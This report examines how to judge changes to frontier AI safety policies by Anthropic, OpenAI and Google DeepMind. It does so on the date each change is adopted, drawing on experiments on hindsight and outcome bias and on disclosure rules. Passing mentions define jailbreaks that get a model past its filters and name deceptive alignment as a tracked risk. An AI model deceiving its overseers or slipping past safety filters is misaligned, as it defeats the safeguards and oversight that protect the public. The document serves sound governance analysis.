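# Judging changes to frontier AI safety policies at the time they are made

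## Frontier safety policies and how companies revise them

In a frontier safety policy, an AI company sets out which safeguards each dangerous ability in its models would require. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day.) METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more did so later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

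The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic went through nine versions in under three years. With each revision, outsiders and many insiders struggle to tell whether the company learned something or gave something up. It is harder but more useful to judge this on the decision date, the day the company adopts the revision, from what people could know by then. The answer looks easier a year later, but by then it is coloured by whether a disaster has happened.

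Nobody has validated a full procedure for judging changes to frontier safety policies at the time they are made. Psychologists have run experiments on hindsight, accident investigators have methods for reconstructing decisions, and other industries have rules for reviewing safety changes before they take effect. The procedure proposed in the following sections combines these parts but has not been tested as a whole.

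### A threshold and its safeguard

A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or some other action once a model reaches it. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk, such as misuse filters, monitoring, delay, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy).

The first row of the main table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives a simple example. The threshold is a system that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic responds with what it calls ASL-3 protections, after "AI Safety Level". These include classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, and rules about which trusted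 users may bypass them. Anthropic also looks for "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its filters, and maintains security controls.

The strength of Anthropic's promises varies within that one row. It makes a *commitment*, a statement that the company will do something, when it says it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". It also *expects*, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting a broader standard, under which individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. For the industry as a whole, the same standard is only a recommendation. A company can therefore weaken a policy without removing any safeguards, by changing "will" to "expect" or "should".

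METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the two levels that OpenAI uses. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

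### Living documents

All twelve policies in METR's comparison include provisions for updating. Anthropic and OpenAI both call theirs a "living document", saying they expect to learn more about the risks and what works against them. That is a fair reason, since the companies are writing rules for abilities that, in many cases, no model yet has. But the phrase also implies that any sentence in the policy may change, including its commitments.

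The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety policy called for a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its revision log that one round finished three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. This is plausible, but a company that simply wanted fewer deadlines would write the same thing, and nobody can tell from the text alone which reason was behind the change.

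The table below covers the first three companies to adopt a policy. The dates for Google's framework come from a list on Google DeepMind's site. The descriptions of the framework's first two versions draw on *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Company and policy | Version | Date | Main content or change |
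|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | First version, built on AI Safety Levels |
| | 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards |
| | 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower range of insiders in the ASL-3 security standard |
| | 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Full rewrite, with Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
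| | 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Reworded threshold for automated AI research |
| | 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Larger role for outside trustees in external review |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| | 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research; new rules on access to Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | First version | Dec 2023 | Original framework |
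| | Version 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | Two thresholds, High and Critical |
| | Rewrite | 18 Aug 2026 | Announcement only |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version, built on Critical Capability Levels |
| | 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | Deceptive alignment alongside misuse |
| | 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | Sharper definitions of the levels; more detail on risk assessment |
| | 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | Additional Tracked Capability Levels; governance section |

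Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI intends to rewrite its framework and said that the current one, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Version numbers and publicity are both poor guides to how much a revision matters. Anthropic described version 2.2 as minor, and it amended only a footnote, but that footnote set out whom the ASL-3 security standard had to keep out. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state; the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 was its only version released without a press release, according to *Google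 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack. Google DeepMind instead added a passage on the new levels to the post that had announced version 3.0 seven months earlier (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Who can change a policy

Under Anthropic's rules for amending its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

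The Trust, then, advises on amendments to the policy but cannot veto them. This is a little odd, because the same policy lets it block some Risk Reports, which are Anthropic's periodic published assessments of the dangers its models pose. A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks that other developers' models already create. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers.

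The publication rule allows Anthropic to publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to comment first. The rule also does not require Anthropic to publish its reasons or evidence, although the change log usually gives some reasons.

A company can also change its safety goals and practices without amending its policy, so the policy's version number will not reflect every change. Anthropic keeps its goals for improving safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public but "not hard commitments". It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Many details of its current safeguards are in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. If its practices depart from those a report describes, Anthropic promises to track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in a later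 report.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also said in advance that it might loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. On paper, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's general amendment rule, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. According to the Substack analysis, Google DeepMind's new governance section is thin, and its framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Laws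 in California and the European Union now impose some duties on companies that change their policies, but the companies still write the policies.

### Reasonable updates, erosion and two other questions

In this report, a revision is a *reasonable update* if the information available on its date supports it, or if other measures offset whatever it loosens. It is *erosion* if it loosens the policy, that information doesn't support the loosening, and no other measures offset it.

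Under these definitions, a looser rule can be a reasonable update. For example, a company might drop a filter because tests have shown it catches nothing, or because new monitoring catches the same misuse. A stricter rule based on poor evidence may waste effort, but it isn't erosion. The classification depends on the evidence available when the company made the change, so a well-supported change isn't erosion even if something later goes wrong, nor does later research turn a lucky guess into a reasonable update.

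Someone judging the six-month testing interval in October 2024 would have wanted to know whether Anthropic had records showing that rushed rounds produced worse tests, and whether anything covered the extra months. The public had only Anthropic's word that rushing made the tests worse. The extra months were partly covered, because a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, also triggered a full assessment. A much larger model would therefore not have waited six months.

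When a company revises its frontier safety policy, people argue about whether the change was wise given the evidence, whether it broke a promise others had relied on, and what the motives were. An answer to one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others, and much of the disagreement seems to come from treating it as if it did.

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in version 3.0 illustrates the promise question. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. However, Holden Karnofsky (2026) pointed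 out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, also conceded that readers could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

Both descriptions are accurate. One concerns the terms of the promise and the other what people understood it to mean, and some of those people had a lot at stake. GovAI notes that policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a company reserved the right to amend its policy, the charge that it broke a promise is weaker but still has some force. Whether the change was wise is a separate question, because a company can break a promise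 for good reasons or make a foolish change that its published terms allow.

Motives are harder to establish and less informative about the change itself. A company can revise a threshold correctly even when it badly wants to release a product, and sincere people can make mistakes. Motives do matter when deciding how much weight to give claims that outsiders cannot check. A general opinion of the company is a poor substitute for examining its motives. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, for instance, praises Anthropic's bold stands and finds other conduct deeply disappointing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that people's views of the company depend on which parts they care about most. Someone could hold any of those views without knowing whether a particular revision was sound.

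### Who has to judge, and what they can see

Of the judges on this list, only directors must approve a change. Anthropic's board and the Trust both receive each Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, and the board also gets quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who send the board those Risk Reports, also propose the amendments. A director who wants a second opinion has to seek it out. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

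Employees may know more than directors about how a safeguard works in practice. Before July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it shares them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, but the policy describes no comparable channel for employees who think an amendment is a mistake.

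Auditors and other outside reviewers see what the company agrees to show them, which can be a lot. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had enough access to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after version 3.4 took effect, so nobody judging that version on its decision date could have used it. Anthropic also commissions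 a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, which by design does not assess the quality of the results.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a regulator there can check whether a company's conduct matches its framework. Checking this does not show whether the company was right to change the framework.

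Journalists sometimes learn things that no official document contains, though their information is often incomplete. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team* a day after first publishing the story. If the report was right, it would be relevant to OpenAI's capacity to carry out its framework. A reader on that date could reasonably have noted the claim and the denial without drawing conclusions from either.

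Researchers without special access can read the published policies, change logs and redacted reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the revised thresholds and new redaction rules. Outsiders can use these documents to establish exactly which words changed and what reasons the company gave, but they can inspect only the supporting evidence that the company has published.

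## What experiments show about judging decisions after the outcome is known

Psychologists have studied how people judge decisions after the outcome is known since the 1970s, and they have found two errors. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as having been more predictable than it was, which distorts their estimate of the risk. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse according to how it turned out, and it can distort a verdict even when the judge knows the risk exactly. Outsiders see so little of the evidence behind a policy revision that waiting to see how it turns out can seem sensible, but waiting exposes their judgment to both errors. When a company loosens a safeguard, they may presume the change was fine if nothing goes wrong and a mistake if an accident follows.

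### A war and two presidential visits

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the supposedly true outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each of the four outcomes had been. Three of the four added sentences were false, so real knowledge of the war cannot explain how the groups' estimates differed.

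Fischhoff ran an experiment six times, with 80 to 100 students each time, to test how hearing an outcome changes the probability people give it. The cases were a war involving the British, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Students who had not heard how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students who heard of an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who had heard nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing of an outcome multiplied its odds by more when it had seemed less likely beforehand, which is worrying for anyone who has to judge a safety policy after a rare accident.

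The news also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who had been told that the British won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, someone who rereads a company's change log after an accident will probably see one sentence as a warning that everybody missed.

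In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than the uninformed students had, so trying to ignore the result made little difference. In a third, 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew the result guessed 8.7 points too high. People make the same kind of guess when they say after an accident that the board must have foreseen it.

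People also tend to misremember their own forecasts once they know the outcome. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a technical report that became a journal article the next year, studied forecasts of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students estimated the chances of fifteen possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, without having warned them, the researchers asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. 116 students answered both times. For events they believed had happened, 67% of those asked after two weeks generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, compared with 84% of those asked after three to six months. The two groups were made up of different students, and the gap between them falls just short of the usual standard of statistical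 significance, so it only suggests that the bias grows with time. For events that students thought had not happened, the bias was weak and could have been due to chance.

The students remembered the past as less surprising than it had been to them. About one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance of happening did happen. An employee who says, after something goes wrong, that they always had doubts about a revision may be sincere but mistaken about what they thought at the time.

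### Rating the decision itself

In Fischhoff's experiments, people misjudged probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, fixed the probabilities in advance and asked people to rate the decision. They gave 15 medical cases to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The man lives in one version of the case and dies in another.

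The students rated the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. The gap was 0.7 points across all the matched pairs of cases. This probably understates the effect, because every student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

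In a medical case, a death might suggest that the physician overlooked something the description leaves out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, telling 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he gambled. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings also depended on what would have happened had he chosen differently. When he took the $200, students rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a company that keeps an expensive safeguard could look foolish simply because a rival dropped one and had no trouble.

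Twenty students is a very small sample, but a much larger study had similar results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

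Unlike the students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, and their average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Only 44 leaned towards "no", and they too rated the successful decision higher. Yet when people explained their ratings in their own words, only about one in six cited the outcome. A panel reviewing a safety policy may therefore disagree, without noticing, about whether the outcome should affect its verdict. In the bypass case it shouldn't, because everyone knew the 8% risk and one patient's death adds nothing to what the physician could have known.

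### A flood, before and after

The experiment closest to judging a safety policy is about a drawbridge. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 30-minute recordings, with slides, to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the recordings, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no ships pass. Ice or debris could catch under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring an operator is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

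Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee, before any flood. Another 26 acted as jurors, after the city had declined to hire an operator and a drifting barge and ice had dammed the river and flooded a bakery, whose owner was suing. Both groups heard nearly identical testimony from six witnesses. A meteorologist said the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years. The judge told the jurors to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision.

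In the committee, 24% found the operator necessary, compared with 57.7% of the jurors, who therefore held the city liable for doing what three quarters of the committee would have done. Like the city, a company that drops a safeguard decides that the risk doesn't justify the precaution, and if disaster follows, people judge that decision knowing about the disaster.

Because the groups were so small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the counts. The two settings also differed, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. The jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski concede may have enlarged the effect.

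The gap between the two groups does not show which was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the committee may have been wrong, because people underestimate things that have not happened yet. They call this a *foresight bias*. Judging a revision as of its decision date removes the influence of the outcome, but people may still be complacent about kinds of accidents nobody has seen.

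### How large the effects are

Researchers usually express such gaps as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small. They estimated that it might change no one's decision in some conditions and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned of. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an effect of similar size. The bias was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, which ask for general facts. A policy revision is more like a case history.

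Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, from 2024, but that study's subject and wording are so close to those of the Brazilian one that the two may report the same data.

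The last column of the table below converts each effect size into a percentage that is easier to interpret, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. For hindsight bias, it is the chance that a random person who knows the outcome would give that outcome a higher probability than a random person who doesn't. For outcome bias, it is the chance that a random person who saw a success would rate the decision higher than a random person who saw a failure. If there were no effect, the chance would be 50%.

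| Source | Evidence | Effect size (*d*) | Chance of a gap in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies of hindsight bias | 0.35 (converted from a correlation of 0.17) | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies of hindsight bias | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hindsight bias, 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | Hindsight bias, 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |
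| Aiyer and colleagues | Outcome bias, physician decides, 345 people | 1.10 | 78% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Outcome bias, patient decides, 347 people | 0.77 | 71% |

Hindsight bias is probably real but modest on average, and it does not appear every time. The flood experiment's gap of 34 points is above the top of Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's range, so it is best read as an extreme case. Outcome bias looks larger, though the figures in the table come from a single medical case, and Aiyer and colleagues think their choice of case may have increased the effect. Even a modest bias can change the result when a board or jury is evenly split, because moving one person in ten is enough.

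### Which remedies help

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* reports that when Fischhoff tried this in 1977, the bias persisted even though people knew about it and had been told to avoid it. Kamin and Rachlinski list other methods that failed in earlier research, including urging people to try harder, making the task more personally relevant and paying for unbiased answers.

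In their own experiment, a third group of 25 students heard the trial with extra instructions. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to picture a winter without a flood and an operator sitting uselessly in a booth. In this group, 56.0% held the city liable, practically the same share as among jurors who received no warning (57.7%).

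Requiring people to produce reasons has worked better. Kamin and Rachlinski cite one earlier study in which participants had to state why other outcomes might have occurred, and another in which they listed facts supporting each possible outcome. Both procedures reduced the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that their own jurors may not have reasoned this way, because the judge only encouraged them to imagine other outcomes and nobody required them to explain why those might have occurred. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues go further in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, saying that several researchers have neutralised the bias by prompting people to consider alternatives.

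That may be too optimistic. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies with some measure against hindsight bias did not, on average, show less of it. Their average covers measures of every kind, so useless warnings could be hiding the benefit of written reasons, but it is hard to be confident that the benefit is large. Writing the reasons down at least takes little effort. A reviewer could list specific reasons why an accident might not have happened or, after a quiet year, specific ways in which things could have gone wrong.

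Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which having people first attend to the intentions behind a decision reduced outcome bias. The effect was stronger for decisions that several people had made together, as a board does. Accident investigators do something similar when they start from what people were trying to achieve.

The surest way to prevent hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from the person judging the decision. Two legal scholars, Wexler and Schopp, proposed splitting negligence trials so that jurors would decide whether a precaution was reasonable before learning what had happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they doubt it would work in a courtroom, because jurors would infer from the lawsuit that an accident had occurred. Reviewers of a frontier safety policy can avoid this problem by judging a revision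 on the day it is decided, when nobody knows the outcome, rather than a year later.

### Lucky escapes and quiet years

People usually raise hindsight to defend decision-makers who say they were blamed unfairly after something went wrong, but the same error can also protect a bad decision. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have found that people tend to treat a near miss as a success, so a risky choice looks sound when luck prevented the harm. If Duluth's barge had drifted past the bridge, the city might have concluded that it didn't need an operator.

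In a milder example from sport, Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it gave almost no information about the strategy. A coach who wins by a point may therefore keep a strategy that should have been reconsidered.

A period without accidents after a policy change is also weaker evidence that the change was harmless than it seems. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks a revision is equally likely to be harmless or an erosion of the policy. The yearly chance of a severe accident is 0.1% if it is harmless and 1% if it is an erosion. After a year without a severe accident, the outsider should lower the probability of an erosion only from 50% to about 49.8%.

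The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Because the two possibilities start out equally likely, the new probability of erosion is the chance of the observation under erosion, divided by the sum of its chances under both possibilities. For one quiet year, that is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.999), or 49.8%.

| What happens | Chance if the revision is harmless | Chance if it is an erosion | New probability of erosion |
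|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 99.9% | 99.0% | 49.8% |
| Ten quiet years | 99.0% | 90.4% | 47.7% |
| An accident in the first year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |

An outsider learns very little from ten years without an accident, because even an erosion that makes a disaster ten times as likely would leave a ten-year period free of accidents nine times out of ten. It would take about 121 years without an accident to bring the probability of erosion down to 25%, and companies revise their policies far more often than that. Waiting seldom settles the matter, because the outsider would learn much only from an accident, and the chance of one in the first year is about 1 in 180.

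Even the 91% depends heavily on the assumptions. If erosion only doubled the risk, an accident would raise the probability of erosion to 67%. If erosion raised the risk tenfold but the outsider initially thought it 10% likely, an accident would raise that probability to 53%. The accident would also have to be of a kind that the revised rule could have affected. For example, the theft of a model would be little evidence about a change to a misuse filter.

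Another limit of the calculation, whatever numbers are used, is that it counts any change that raised the risk as erosion, even one that the evidence supported at the time. An accident is good evidence that the risk was high, but whether the company could have known this depends on the information it had when it made the change.

Smaller, more frequent events are more useful to wait for. Suppose a company drops a filter, and the yearly chance of at least one successful jailbreak of the kind the filter used to catch is 20% if the change was harmless and 60% if it eroded safety. If the probability of erosion starts at 50%, a year without such a jailbreak would lower it to 33%, and a year with one would raise it to 75%. These updates are only valid if somebody is looking for jailbreaks and reports what they find.

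### When an outcome is fair evidence

It can be reasonable to judge an outcome more likely after learning that it happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. The first four draws, with each ball put back, produce two of each colour, and the fifth is blue. It is right to conclude that blue was somewhat more likely than it had seemed. If every mixture was equally plausible at the start, the estimated chance of drawing blue should rise from 50% to 57%. Fischhoff notes that no comparable calculation exists for a one-off event such as the Gurkha war, so some of the apparent bias in the experiments might be reasonable learning. His second and third experiments are harder to explain this way, because people also misjudged what they or others would have thought without knowing the outcome.

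*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments from 2023 in which hindsight bias appeared together with better estimates of new cases. On this account, people revise what they know when they learn the answer, which is useful, but they can no longer recover what they thought before and so misremember it.

Baron and Hershey also allow outcomes some weight when the judge knows much less than the decision-maker did. For example, a physician may have seen something alarming in a patient's notes. Someone who can't read the notes is entitled to be more suspicious if the patient dies, especially if the physician has a motive to hide their contents. Outsiders judging AI companies are often in this position, so an accident should raise their suspicions more than those of a director who saw the test results, though the sensible next step is to ask for the results. *Hindsight Evidence*,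 an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes how courts treat outcomes as relevant in some cases and not in others, "in a scattershot fashion".

Reviewers can avoid much of the difficulty by separating whether last year's revision was reasonable from what the policy should say next. A company should use everything it has learned when writing the next version, including lessons from accidents that nobody could have foreseen, but a reviewer should leave those lessons out when judging last year's revision. A company can therefore be right to reverse a change that was reasonable when it was made.

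### From students to boards and policy texts

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who worked alone, had no stake in the answer and spent a few minutes on each case. Expertise may reduce the problem but does not seem to eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons, in physicians making diagnoses and in nurses evaluating staff. However, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task made a difference, and Aiyer and colleagues mention research in which senior people showed less outcome bias. Group discussion might reduce hindsight bias or make it worse, and Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that its effect was unknown. None of the experiments described here tested a panel of experts who deliberated over a safety policy.

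The participants also had much clearer information than a policy revision provides. Baron and Hershey's students knew the exact chance of death, and the jurors in the Duluth case had a cost, a damage figure and a threshold of 10%. Reviewers of a change to a frontier safety policy have a redrafted paragraph, a short explanation from the company and perhaps a redacted report. They aren't given the probability of a catastrophe before or after the change, and they may not agree on what the new wording permits. The experiments give good reason to judge the change without regard to its outcome, but they don't help reviewers interpret the new wording.

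## Collecting the record and comparing the old text with the new

To judge a revision, a reviewer first collects the record on the decision date, while the old text is still easy to find and nobody knows the outcome. The reviewer then compares the old and new texts clause by clause. Outsiders can do both steps, though insiders can do them better.

Saving copies quickly matters because companies edit their web pages. Google DeepMind, for example, added its explanation of version 3.1 to an older post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A few paragraphs above the addition, the post still announces the "third iteration" as news of "today". A line at the top gives the date of the update, but a reader without an earlier copy cannot tell whether the older text changed too.

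### The evidence file

The file should hold the old and new texts, a redline (a copy marking every deletion and addition), the company's changelog and any other explanation it gave, the latest test results for its models, and a list of what is not public. Each item needs the date the reviewer obtained it, because a reason the company publishes three weeks after the change may be sincere, but it may also be a reply to critics.

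Old versions are sometimes easy to get. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists all four versions of its framework with their dates. For other companies, public trackers can help. AGORA keeps superseded policies and labels them "defunct", but it warns that its plain-text copies may omit footnotes and tables. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended only a footnote, so such a copy could have missed the entire revision. METR's comparison of twelve policies is more useful for checking whether a clause is common in the industry, but it covers Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which the companies have since replaced.

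Software can produce a redline in seconds, but if the company has also reorganised the document, the redline will mark nearly every line as new and be almost useless. Listing each duty in the old text and looking for its counterpart in the new one is slower but works better. The comparison has to start from the old text because a deleted duty doesn't appear in the new one.

Test results show how close the company's models were to a threshold when it changed the rule. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were approaching it (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). To check whether this happened, a reviewer needs test results from the same weeks, which may not be public. Shortly before the revision, OpenAI released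 GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

Missing results belong on the list of what is not public. The list keeps a reviewer from assuming that a company had no evidence just because it published none, and a director or regulator can use it to decide what to ask for.

Insiders can fill some of the gaps with unredacted risk reports, board papers, earlier drafts and written objections from staff. At OpenAI, the written proposal for the April 2025 revision would be especially useful. The framework that OpenAI (2023) adopted in December 2023 required any team proposing a change to write up the new wording with a summary of the evidence for it "(and evidence against)". The proposal then had to go to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, with a copy to the board. If OpenAI followed its own rule, this summary existed before the revision,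 and a director could have asked to see it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include that rule. The advisory group still reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but nobody has to set out the evidence on both sides. Even insiders may therefore have a thinner record of OpenAI's next revision.

### What the law requires companies to publish

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $1 million per violation. Its publication rules, now in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification",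 it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A company could reword a footnote, decide that the change is immaterial, and give no reason for it. The 30 days are also a problem, because on the decision date a reviewer may have the new text without the justification or, if the company has no stricter rule of its own, neither. The reviewer should keep the file open for the full 30 days and separate anything that arrives late from what was available on the first day.

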